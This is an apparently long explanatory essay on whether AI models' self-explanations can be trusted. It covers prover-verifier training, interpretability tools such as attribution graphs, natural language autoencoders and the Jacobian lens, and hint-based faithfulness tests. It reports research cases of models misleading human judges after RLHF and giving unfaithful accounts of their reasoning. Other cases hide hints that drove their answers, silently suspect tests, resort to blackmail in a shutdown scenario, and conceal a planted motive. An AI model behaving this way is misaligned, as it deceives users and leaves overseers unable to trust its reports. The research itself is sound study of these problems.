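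In each round of training, the researchers first train the verifier on solutions they know to be right or wrong, including the sneaky prover's earlier ones. Then they hold the verifier fixed and train both provers against it. The sneaky prover produces mistakes that the verifier misses, and the next verifier learns to catch them. Without a sneaky prover, the verifier would be trained on few deliberate tricks, and the helpful prover could get high scores for a style that merely looks trustworthy.

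The researchers then gave solutions to human readers, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each was correct. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. No human readers had taken part in the training, so making solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for people to check. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to judge, and OpenAI reported that readers in a hurry made nearly twice as many errors on them.

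One round of training for legibility through the game produced only about half the accuracy gain of training for correct answers alone, a shortfall the researchers call a "legibility tax". They also needed to know the right answers in advance, and a result on school arithmetic with a 45-second limit may not extend to a long legal or medical argument. As a by-product, the method also trains a model that is good at fooling people.

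Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that ordinary training can have that effect when nobody intends it. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and researchers then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues gave human judges three to ten minutes to assess programs written to solve set problems and answers to questions about a long text.

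After the training, the model was no better at either task but was better at convincing the judges. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programs. The model had learned to make up evidence or cherry-pick it from the text. It also wrote programs that passed the simple tests a person would try but failed more thorough ones.

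These two results are consistent. Kirchner and colleagues knew which solutions were right, so the helpful prover gained nothing from a convincing error. In the training Wen and colleagues studied, a convincing error could be rewarded as much as a correct answer. Asking a model to please its readers is therefore fairly safe when something else checks whether its answers are correct, but risky when the readers' approval is the only check. Unfortunately, people most need an explanation when they don't know the answer.

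Later work has relaxed one of these limits. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier to grade whole written proofs and identify their faults, instead of comparing a final answer with a known one. A further check tested whether the faults were real, so that the verifier would not be rewarded for inventing them. DeepSeek then used the verifier's grades to train a prover, which reached gold-medal standard on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. These problems are well beyond school arithmetic, but the verifier graded proofs for rigour, and DeepSeek did not test whether ordinary readers found the proofs easier to check.

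Developers can also avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work. One model solves the problem by any method, and another translates the solution into a form that a person or a computer can check. The solver gives up no accuracy, but somebody has to check that the translation matches the original. OpenAI divided the work in roughly this way for Navier–Stokes, where Astra produced the Lean version of a proof that another model had found, and Hansen's team found that the two did not match. A translator that writes in English and learns from readers' approval has the same incentive as the model that Wen and colleagues trained.

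## How Claude added 36 and 59, and how it said it did

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the paper that came with it seem to contain different arguments. A language model can likewise describe a different method from the one it used, even for simple addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59.

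The researchers asked the model to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, and it correctly gave 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). This is the method schools teach, but the model had used a different one.

### Two paths to 95

The model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer. Parts that respond to numbers near 36 and parts that respond to numbers near 60 together activated a part that represents "the sum is near 92". Both the labels and the arithmetic are approximate, so this calculation doesn't give exactly 95.

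The other calculation dealt only with last digits. One part of the model responded to a number ending in 6 and another to a number ending in 9. Together they activated a part for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which activated "the sum ends in 5". The model has memorised this fact, much as people memorise one-digit sums.

The first path makes numbers around 92 more probable, the second does the same for numbers that end in 5, and 95 is the only number that fits both.

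None of these steps corresponds to carrying. The school method completes the tens column only after carrying the 1 from the ones column, but the model's estimate of 92 already uses both numbers in full. The model's explanation was right that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, but the rest of it doesn't match anything the researchers found.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. Its ability to add came from training that adjusted its internal values until it predicted the right numbers, without anyone showing it a method for doing the calculation internally.

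The explanation is legible and plausible but not faithful. When the model adds correctly, "I carried the 1" still predicts its answers perfectly, because every correct method gives the same total. But the two methods would produce different mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry goes wrong only on sums that need a carry, whereas a bad estimate of size could put any sum out by ten. Someone who believed the explanation would look for errors only in sums that need a carry, and could miss errors in the others.

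### How the researchers traced the sum

A model's activations are hard to read, partly because a single neuron, a small unit of calculation, typically responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore built a *replacement model*, a second network that imitates the first using more readable parts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

Within each layer, *attention* moves information between tokens, and the neurons then process it. The replacement model keeps the attention and swaps the neurons for *features*, 30 million of them in the version for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained it to reproduce the neurons' output and penalised it for using many features at once, so only about 235 are active at a typical token. A feature often responds to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

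To label the addition features, the researchers ran the model on every sum from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. They plotted each feature's response on a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because it responds to 40 + 52 and to 50 + 42. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" appears as evenly spaced dots.

They then drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram with a node for each active feature and an arrow wherever one feature feeds another. The strength of an arrow is the activity of the first feature multiplied by a weight, and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. If "ends in 6" has an activity of 4, "ends in 9" has an activity of 6, and both arrows have a weight of 0.5, the two features contribute 2 and 3. The feature they feed then receives 5 and switches on if its threshold is below 5. Even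 a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the weak ones and a researcher groups similar features by hand.

The graph has a middle step, "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", because a feature of this kind can't recognise a sum directly. Suppose a feature is meant to switch on whenever two numbers add up to 5. Its input is one amount for the first number plus another for the second, so the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same combined total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs both pass the threshold, at least one of the others must pass it too, even though those pairs add up to 4 and 6. The model therefore first recognises particular pairs, as if in a lookup table, and then combines the pairs that share an answer.

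All of this describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers reversed the activity of chosen features in Claude itself and recorded what changed. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the whole last-digit path became inactive, but the estimate of size stayed mostly intact. That is hard to reconcile with carrying, in which the tens depend on the ones. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the last digit. When they suppressed "ends in 9", the same reasoning would give 92 (from 6 + 6), but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise caution in interpreting such numerical patterns.

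A list of academic references provided a better test. The model was about to write the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and could work it out by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active here too, although nobody had asked for a sum. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses this feature to add.

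Ameisen and colleagues also point to earlier research on neurons in other language models that found similar rules of thumb for addition. Together, this is good evidence that the two paths exist. The evidence that the model does no carrying is a bit weaker, because the method doesn't capture everything.

The same tools can support a model's account as well as undermine it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude wrote out its working for the square root of 0.64, it had internal features for the intermediate step, finding the square root of 64. When Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one.

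### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they say that even in those examples they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The largest gap in the graphs is attention. A graph shows what information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it. For example, Claude answers B when asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks B as the correct option, but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

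The replacement model is also an imperfect copy, so for each prompt the researchers add "error nodes", which make up the difference from the original but have no readable meaning. When they tried a request for malware with some words scrambled, almost every node on those words was an error node, so they couldn't trace why Claude refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model sometimes gives an answer because one feature has switched another off.

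A model that copied another's outputs perfectly could still compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same change in the original model and the copy. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. An attribution graph can therefore be unfaithful too, for much the same reason as a self-explanation.

Addition is about the easiest case, because the researchers could test each feature on every two-digit sum. When they labelled features from ordinary text alone, they made many mistakes, such as labelling a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect to do worse with features involved in refusing a request, since nobody can list every possible request.

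A trained researcher needs one to two hours to get the gist of a graph, and longer to test it. Each graph covers one word or number in an answer, and Anthropic reported needing a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words. Our loan applicant couldn't do this analysis, and her bank probably wouldn't do it for every refusal. An auditor could use it on a few suspicious decisions, but should expect to learn nothing from most of them. Researchers have since built tools called natural language autoencoders to translate activations into English.

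### Training a model to describe itself

If a model explains itself badly because it learned from people's explanations of themselves, it might improve if trained on accurate explanations of itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using tens of thousands of examples. Writing that many by hand from attribution graphs would take years, so they automatically generated the correct answers to three kinds of question.

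The first kind asks what a direction in the model's activations represents. The researchers insert the direction into the prompt as if it were a word. If the direction responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".

In the second, researchers change the model's internal state. While the model completes "Paris is the capital of", they replace part of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes, and if so, whether it becomes "Italy".

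The third is about which part of the input mattered. The researchers add "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer predicts whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. Earlier research found that models often don't mention such hints in their chain of thought, even when the hint decided the answer.

| Question | Model trained to explain itself | Different model trained to explain it | Model without this training |
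|---|---|---|---|
| What a direction represents (score out of 100) | 76.2 | 74.1 | 40.1 |
| Effect of changing the internal state (% exactly right) | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Effect of removing the hint (% exactly right) | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

In the first row, the model being explained is Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion learned values, and the different model explaining it is Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model in the same family. Another language model graded the descriptions. In the other two rows, Llama-3.1-8B explains Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size.

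Training clearly helps. The advantage over a stronger model is less clear, because only the first row tests it and the gap there is two points. The two models tied on a second measure, how well a description predicts where the direction is active. The gap was much wider on whole activations, which neither model was trained on. The smaller model's descriptions of itself had a correlation of 0.50 with the true pattern in that test, compared with 0.34 for the larger model's.

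Li and colleagues call this advantage "privileged access", which makes it sound like introspection. However, two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its directions about as well as it did itself. The larger model also improved a lot, from 63.9 to 74.1, when the researchers first trained a layer to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format. What seems to help is having similar activations, and a sibling model has those too. (Strictly, the explainer is never the same model as the one it explains, because the extra training changes it.)

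The third question is the most useful one for an ordinary citizen. A loan applicant wants to know whether the decision would have been different without her postcode, and a trained model could tell her in a sentence. But it would be wrong about one time in six, even on a test as simple as this one, and the bank could get a more reliable answer by deleting the postcode and running the model again. Li and colleagues say that when the stakes are high, people must always check self-descriptions against more rigorous methods.

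The researchers didn't train a model to explain its arithmetic, so this work doesn't show whether Claude could learn to describe its two paths. Some internal states may be easier to report than others. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses later research that found a "reportable" part of a language model's activity in its middle layers.

### People misreport their reasons too

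People also give false explanations of how they made a decision, and we still hold them accountable. Why should we expect more of an AI?

The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. They asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced their choice.

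In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Pairs like this raised the rate at which students gave the expected answer, in this case Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide".

This looks much like Claude's account of its sum, and a third experiment suggests why. Students read an extract from a novel, some with a certain passage and some without. The passage made no detectable difference to how moved they were, but most of those who had read it said it had made the extract more moving. Those who hadn't read it predicted almost exactly the same effect. Both groups may have been relying on a general theory of what moves readers, as Claude seems to have relied on a general account of how people add.

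The comparison has limits. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies don't show that people can never report their reasons accurately. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) notes that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but that no experimental programme was continuing its work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the causes behind it. On this view, a shopper could accurately report comparing the stockings and still not know why the last pair looked best. This distinction doesn't do much to defend Claude's explanation, because "I carried the 1" is a claim about the process itself.

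Even if the objection is right about people, employers and courts can still hold them to account, because they can use evidence that doesn't depend on people knowing their own minds. Imagine a loan officer who is harsher on whichever file lies on the left of her desk, and who would sincerely deny it. Her employer could find out by comparing her decisions, as lawyers do with a judge's rulings, and a court could check whether the reasons she wrote down match the file.

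These checks can also be run on an AI, and some work better than they do on people. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't repeat a shopper's first look at the stockings, so they could detect the effect of position across 52 people but couldn't tell which of them it had swayed. If a bank has kept the version of the model it used, it can submit one applicant's file a thousand times, changing only the postcode each time. The applicant can't do that herself, so somebody has to run the test for her or make the bank run it.

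Our ordinary knowledge of other people is harder to replace. An employer has a rough idea of how a tired or prejudiced loan officer goes wrong, and so knows which decisions to compare. Experience with schoolchildren wouldn't lead anyone to guess that Claude estimates the sum at 92 and works out the last digit separately. Lindsey and colleagues expect that the hardest step in studying a model will often be thinking of the right hypothesis. Their graphs could help an auditor most with that step, even if they work only a quarter of the time.

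The loan officer can also be sacked, and once she has given a reason, she can make herself stick to it. Claude has no job to lose, and telling it that it doesn't really carry the 1 won't change how it adds, so any consequences have to fall on the bank.

The objection does show that people can be held accountable for an AI's decisions even if the AI is bad at introspection. But it doesn't help a bank that wants to use the model's own explanation to justify refusing a loan, because we wouldn't let a loan officer's explanation settle the matter either.

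## Translating a model's internal states into plain English

A trained researcher needs an hour or two to read an attribution graph, and a model that explains its own answer may give a false account. In May 2026 researchers at Anthropic published another method, which translates activations into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and the results of using it on Claude. An autoencoder is a program that compresses data and then tries to rebuild the original from the compressed version, which in this case is a short piece of English.

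### From numbers to words and back

The researchers start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five snippets of text describing the activation. The other, the *reconstructor*, receives only this description and has to produce the original activation from it.

The researchers can't check a description directly because nobody has a correct one to compare it with. Instead, they measure how closely the activation rebuilt from the description matches the original. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to a close match, and it makes the reconstructor better at rebuilding activations from those descriptions.

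Without training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore give Claude Opus 4.5 many text snippets and ask what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They first train the verbalizer to write Claude's guesses and the reconstructor to read them. So the verbalizer begins by imitating a model that has seen the text but not the activations.

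The measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

> FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) ÷ (average squared distance of the real activations from their mean)

It equals 1 if every rebuilt activation is perfect, and 0 if the reconstructor does no better than giving the average activation every time.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the model produced (1, 0) when it read about dogs and (0, 1) when it read about soup. The mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation's squared distance from it is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The verbalizer writes "dogs" for the first activation and "soup" for the second. The reconstructor turns these words into (0.9, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8). The squared errors are 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.1 and 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2, which average 0.15. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is therefore 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

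Learning from the guesses brought the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study.

### A planned rhyme and a rigged calculator

Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit.

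The verbalizer might only have made a good guess, since most people would think of a rabbit too. To test this, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation at the end of the first line. Claude then wrote, for example, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

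The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. A sceptic could also argue that adding anything related to mice to a model makes it more likely to write "mouse".

Another experiment mostly avoids that objection. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but its background instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference as before. Claude gave odd numbers much more often, although neither word names a number. But the behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to occur in the version of Claude that outside programmers can use.

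In an example closer to the sum of 36 and 59, the researchers gave Claude a calculation whose answer is 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions of its internal states suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this.

### Suspicions the model did not voice

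Developers test a model's behaviour with invented scenarios, but good behaviour means less if the model can tell that the scenario is invented. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Claude chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test. But a description of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

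To measure how common this is, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and counted a response as aware if the description at any of them referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16% in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although Claude never said it suspected a test there. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations. It exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 tests, and on seven of those ten, Claude's own text never mentioned being tested.

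Nobody can directly check whether Claude believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed things that should strengthen or weaken that belief. When they rewrote the questions to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed level on all 11 tests, though several of the drops were small enough to be chance. The rate rose when they pushed Claude's activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it.

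This is decent evidence that the descriptions track something real, but the percentages mean little by themselves, because sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would have raised them. The method also misses cases, since in the blackmail test it found less awareness than Claude expressed in its own text. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to a stated suspicion didn't mention it.

### An auditing game

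For another test, the researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted motive. Anthropic had trained it on made-up documents about an Oxford study of rating models, which developers use in training to predict what people will like. In the fictional study, all such models shared 52 preferences, such as one for recipes containing chocolate. Anthropic then trained Haiku to act on 47 of them and to conceal why.

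An AI agent had to discover the motive by questioning the model and examining its internals. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read the descriptions, and in under 3% when it had only other tools.

That is a large improvement, although the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The layer also mattered, because descriptions from a later layer didn't mention rating models. An agent that could search the made-up documents did well without descriptions, so the descriptions help most when nobody can find the data responsible for a model's behaviour.

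### False descriptions that still work

Many statements in the descriptions are false. According to one description, the text given to Claude contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it didn't. A reader can catch this error by looking at the text, but she has nothing to check a statement about the model's thinking against. The rate of false statements about the text stayed roughly flat during training, even as the FVE rose.

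Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description's statements about the general theme of a text are more reliable than its statements about names or quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a particular chronicle that the text never mentions. They also found that statements that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and don't rely on single claims.

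A group outside Anthropic tested how much the result depends on the initial guesses. They used Anthropic's published code on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. In one run, they added a sentence to every guess saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The main training removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping to rebuild the activation. In another run, they asked Claude to make its guesses false.

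| | Started from ordinary guesses | Started from false guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before the main training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Statements true of the text before the main training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Statements true of the text after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the statements were true. By the end, a verbalizer whose statements were almost all false allowed nearly as good a reconstruction as the ordinary verbalizer did. The main training also made the ordinary verbalizer less accurate.

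This was a small, rather old model, and the group used a fifth as much training data as Anthropic had used for the same model. Anthropic's verbalizer for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. About 64% of its statements about themes were true, but only 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Its reconstruction score (FVE) was 0.61, lower than both scores for the small model, so a higher score doesn't imply more accurate descriptions.

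### Why a good match does not make a description true

Suppose the verbalizer in the earlier example had learned to write "soup" for the dog activation and "dogs" for the soup activation, and the reconstructor had learned to read them that way. The rebuilt activations would be the same and the FVE would still be 0.7, but every description would be false. The score measures whether the two models share a code. Starting from English guesses encourages them to use words in their normal senses, and a penalty for drifting too far from those guesses helps keep the text readable, but neither rewards a description for being true.

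Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The FVE barely fell, which suggests that the information is in the text's meaning rather than in peculiar wording. These tests wouldn't catch the swap of dogs and soup, though, because a false statement remains false when it is translated accurately.

False statements can also persist when a few true ones account for most of the score. The outside group noticed that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it was supposed to make everything up. When they trained an autoencoder using only the final paragraph of each guess, which deals with that last word, its FVE still reached 0.67. The other paragraphs seem to add little to the score, so training does little to correct them.

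Even a true description may not be faithful to the model's reasoning. The verbalizer is also a language model, so it might infer something from an activation that the original model never inferred. Or the activation may contain a fact that the model doesn't use. A description of our loan applicant's file might mention a poor neighbourhood because her postcode is in it, even if the postcode made no difference to the decision.

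The descriptions can still give researchers a useful lead. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and its descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began. The researchers suspected that the model was guessing the user's native language. They looked for a cause and found training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. Those examples are good evidence for the explanation even if the descriptions that led to them were partly wrong.

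### The words a model is poised to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which doesn't need a second model to write sentences. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use it to look for words that a model is ready to output, whether or not it ever does. The tool is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.

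For each number in an activation, the researchers calculate roughly how much a tiny increase would raise the score of every token in the model's vocabulary, either immediately or later in the text. They average the results over 1,000 texts to get weights that reflect what the model tends to say in general. If increasing a number by 0.01 raises the score of "spider" by 0.02 on average, that number gets a weight of 2 for "spider". To read a new activation, they calculate a total for each token by multiplying every number by its weight for that token and adding up the results. The tokens with the highest totals form the readout.

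Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the model's middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues call the part of an activation made up of such words the J-space. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, but it has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each idea into its J-space part and the rest. When they replaced the J-space part with that of another idea, the new idea was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest.

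The J-space matters for silent reasoning too. When researchers took an unspoken reasoning step, such as "spider", and swapped its J-space part for that of another idea, the model's final answer changed to match the new idea in 61% of trials. Swapping only the part outside the J-space changed the answer to match in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers also kept the new idea from re-entering the J-space.

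Other abilities bypass the J-space. The researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" during this task too, so a word can appear in the readout without affecting what the model does.

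Claude can also break lines of text at the right width, which requires tracking how many characters a line contains. No numbers appear in the lens while it does this. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not affect where Claude broke its lines.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude's performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero when the researchers removed the strongest J-space contents throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently and extracted facts from passages about as well as before.

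This may help explain why Claude misdescribed its addition. In a longer sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers, but not how the model added 4 to 17. Perhaps Claude can report intermediate results but not the routines that produce them. If so, people would get truer answers by asking a model what it concluded at each step than by asking how it reached those conclusions. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also connect the J-space with the addition result, but caution that there isn't enough evidence yet.

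### What the invited reviewers doubted

Anthropic had invited the commentaries from three groups of outside researchers. All three took the central finding seriously, but each had reservations.

Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study AI and consciousness, accept that some of a model's representations are specially available for reporting and reasoning, but they aren't convinced that these form one connected system. Some might be used for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with little influence on each other. They also point out that the lens has entries only for single tokens, so an idea like "sheepdog", which may take more than one, can be missing from the readout even if the model could easily talk about it. The border of the J-space is therefore only a rough guide to what a model can put into words.

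Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache ask whether an idea enters the J-space all at once or gradually. Anthropic's later analyses suggest a fairly abrupt switch when the evidence is ambiguous, but the two reviewers don't think this has been fully demonstrated.

The most practical review is by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, another downloadable model. Several worked, at least weakly, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda says this could be because they made mistakes or because the model is less capable. He expects the lens to miss important things, produce many false alarms, and be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them.

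Nanda also questions one of the more alarming results. When Anthropic suppressed words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes threatened blackmail, which it had never done before. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised a test. Nanda objects that suppressing a word also makes the model less likely to write it, and that what a model writes can change what it does next. He still thinks there is probably some real effect. He is not fully convinced that natural language autoencoders are a good way to detect a model's awareness of being tested, but their results tend to agree with the other tool's, which he counts somewhat in favour of both.

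### Who could use these tools

A lay citizen could read a list of words from the Jacobian lens, but she would have to work out what connects them. An autoencoder's output is more like a story, which is easier to follow and also easier to believe. Much of the text is still technical. For example, the description of the couplet begins "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern". The writing also gets worse as training goes on. Anyone can understand the sentence about a constructed scenario, but she can't tell from the text whether it is one of the true ones.

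An ordinary citizen would need an expert to vouch for a plain-English description of a model's internal states. The expert would compare the description with the original text, check whether the same theme recurs at neighbouring tokens, and then change the input or the activations to test whether the theme affects the answer. Anthropic tries to confirm its own findings by independent methods before it fully trusts them.

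These checks also cost money. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized Google model, and the main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The trained autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so using it on a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. The lens is much cheaper. Nanda's group built one for a far larger Qwen model in about an hour on eight processors.

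Both tools need a model's activations, and only Anthropic has Claude's. Anthropic has released the code for both tools, along with trained autoencoders for several downloadable models, and anyone can try them on the website Neuronpedia. This helps researchers, but it doesn't let outsiders examine Claude. If our applicant's bank used Claude through an ordinary subscription, it would receive only text. The bank and the applicant would both have to rely on Anthropic to run the tools and report the results, even if they reflected badly on its own product. An ombudsman or court that wanted an independent reading would need the power to make Anthropic give outside experts access to Claude's activations.

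## Testing stated reasons with planted hints and changed questions

Outsiders who can't see a model's activations can still test its stated reasons by changing the question and seeing how the answer changes. One method is to plant a hint in the question and check whether the model reports using it. Another is to check whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a slightly different question. Self-explanations have mostly done badly on the first test and fairly well on the second, and researchers disagree about what each test measures.

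### Planting a hint

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say D. Then they ask again with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, they read its chain of thought to see whether it mentions the professor. They ignore questions where the answer stays the same, because there is no evidence that the hint affected those answers.

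Because the researchers added the hint themselves, they have good evidence that it changed the answer. A few answers will still change by chance, since a model can respond differently when asked the same question twice. Some researchers therefore turn off the randomness in how the model picks tokens.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team arranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, say B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models never mentioned the pattern in their explanations, and they argued in detail for the wrong answers they picked.

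Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on two reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%. One type of hint was a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. The model had to decide whether to use that answer. When the models used this type of hint, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains of thought that omitted a hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving hints out to save space.

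Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, hoping it would rely more on its written working and so report its reasons more truthfully. The rate at which it mentioned hints rose at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the scenarios their explanations mentioned using the hint in under 2% of cases. Anthropic gives the example of a question about what increases the risk of cancer, where the hint wrongly points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint. A reader without medical knowledge would have little reason to doubt it.

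Anthropic points out that these were artificial quizzes, and that the models didn't need a chain of thought to answer the questions. On a harder task, a model might have to write down what it relies on. Researchers test separately whether an answer depends on the written reasoning, by deleting or altering the text.

### Why the rates vary so much

R1's 39% figure is an average over several kinds of hint, and other researchers have found different rates for the same model. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, report that R1 described the influence of a Stanford professor's opinion 59% of the time. Barez and colleagues note that in the same study DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's training in long reasoning, mentioned hints only 7% of the time.

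Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful hints. It rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint, which shows that these hints affected it too.

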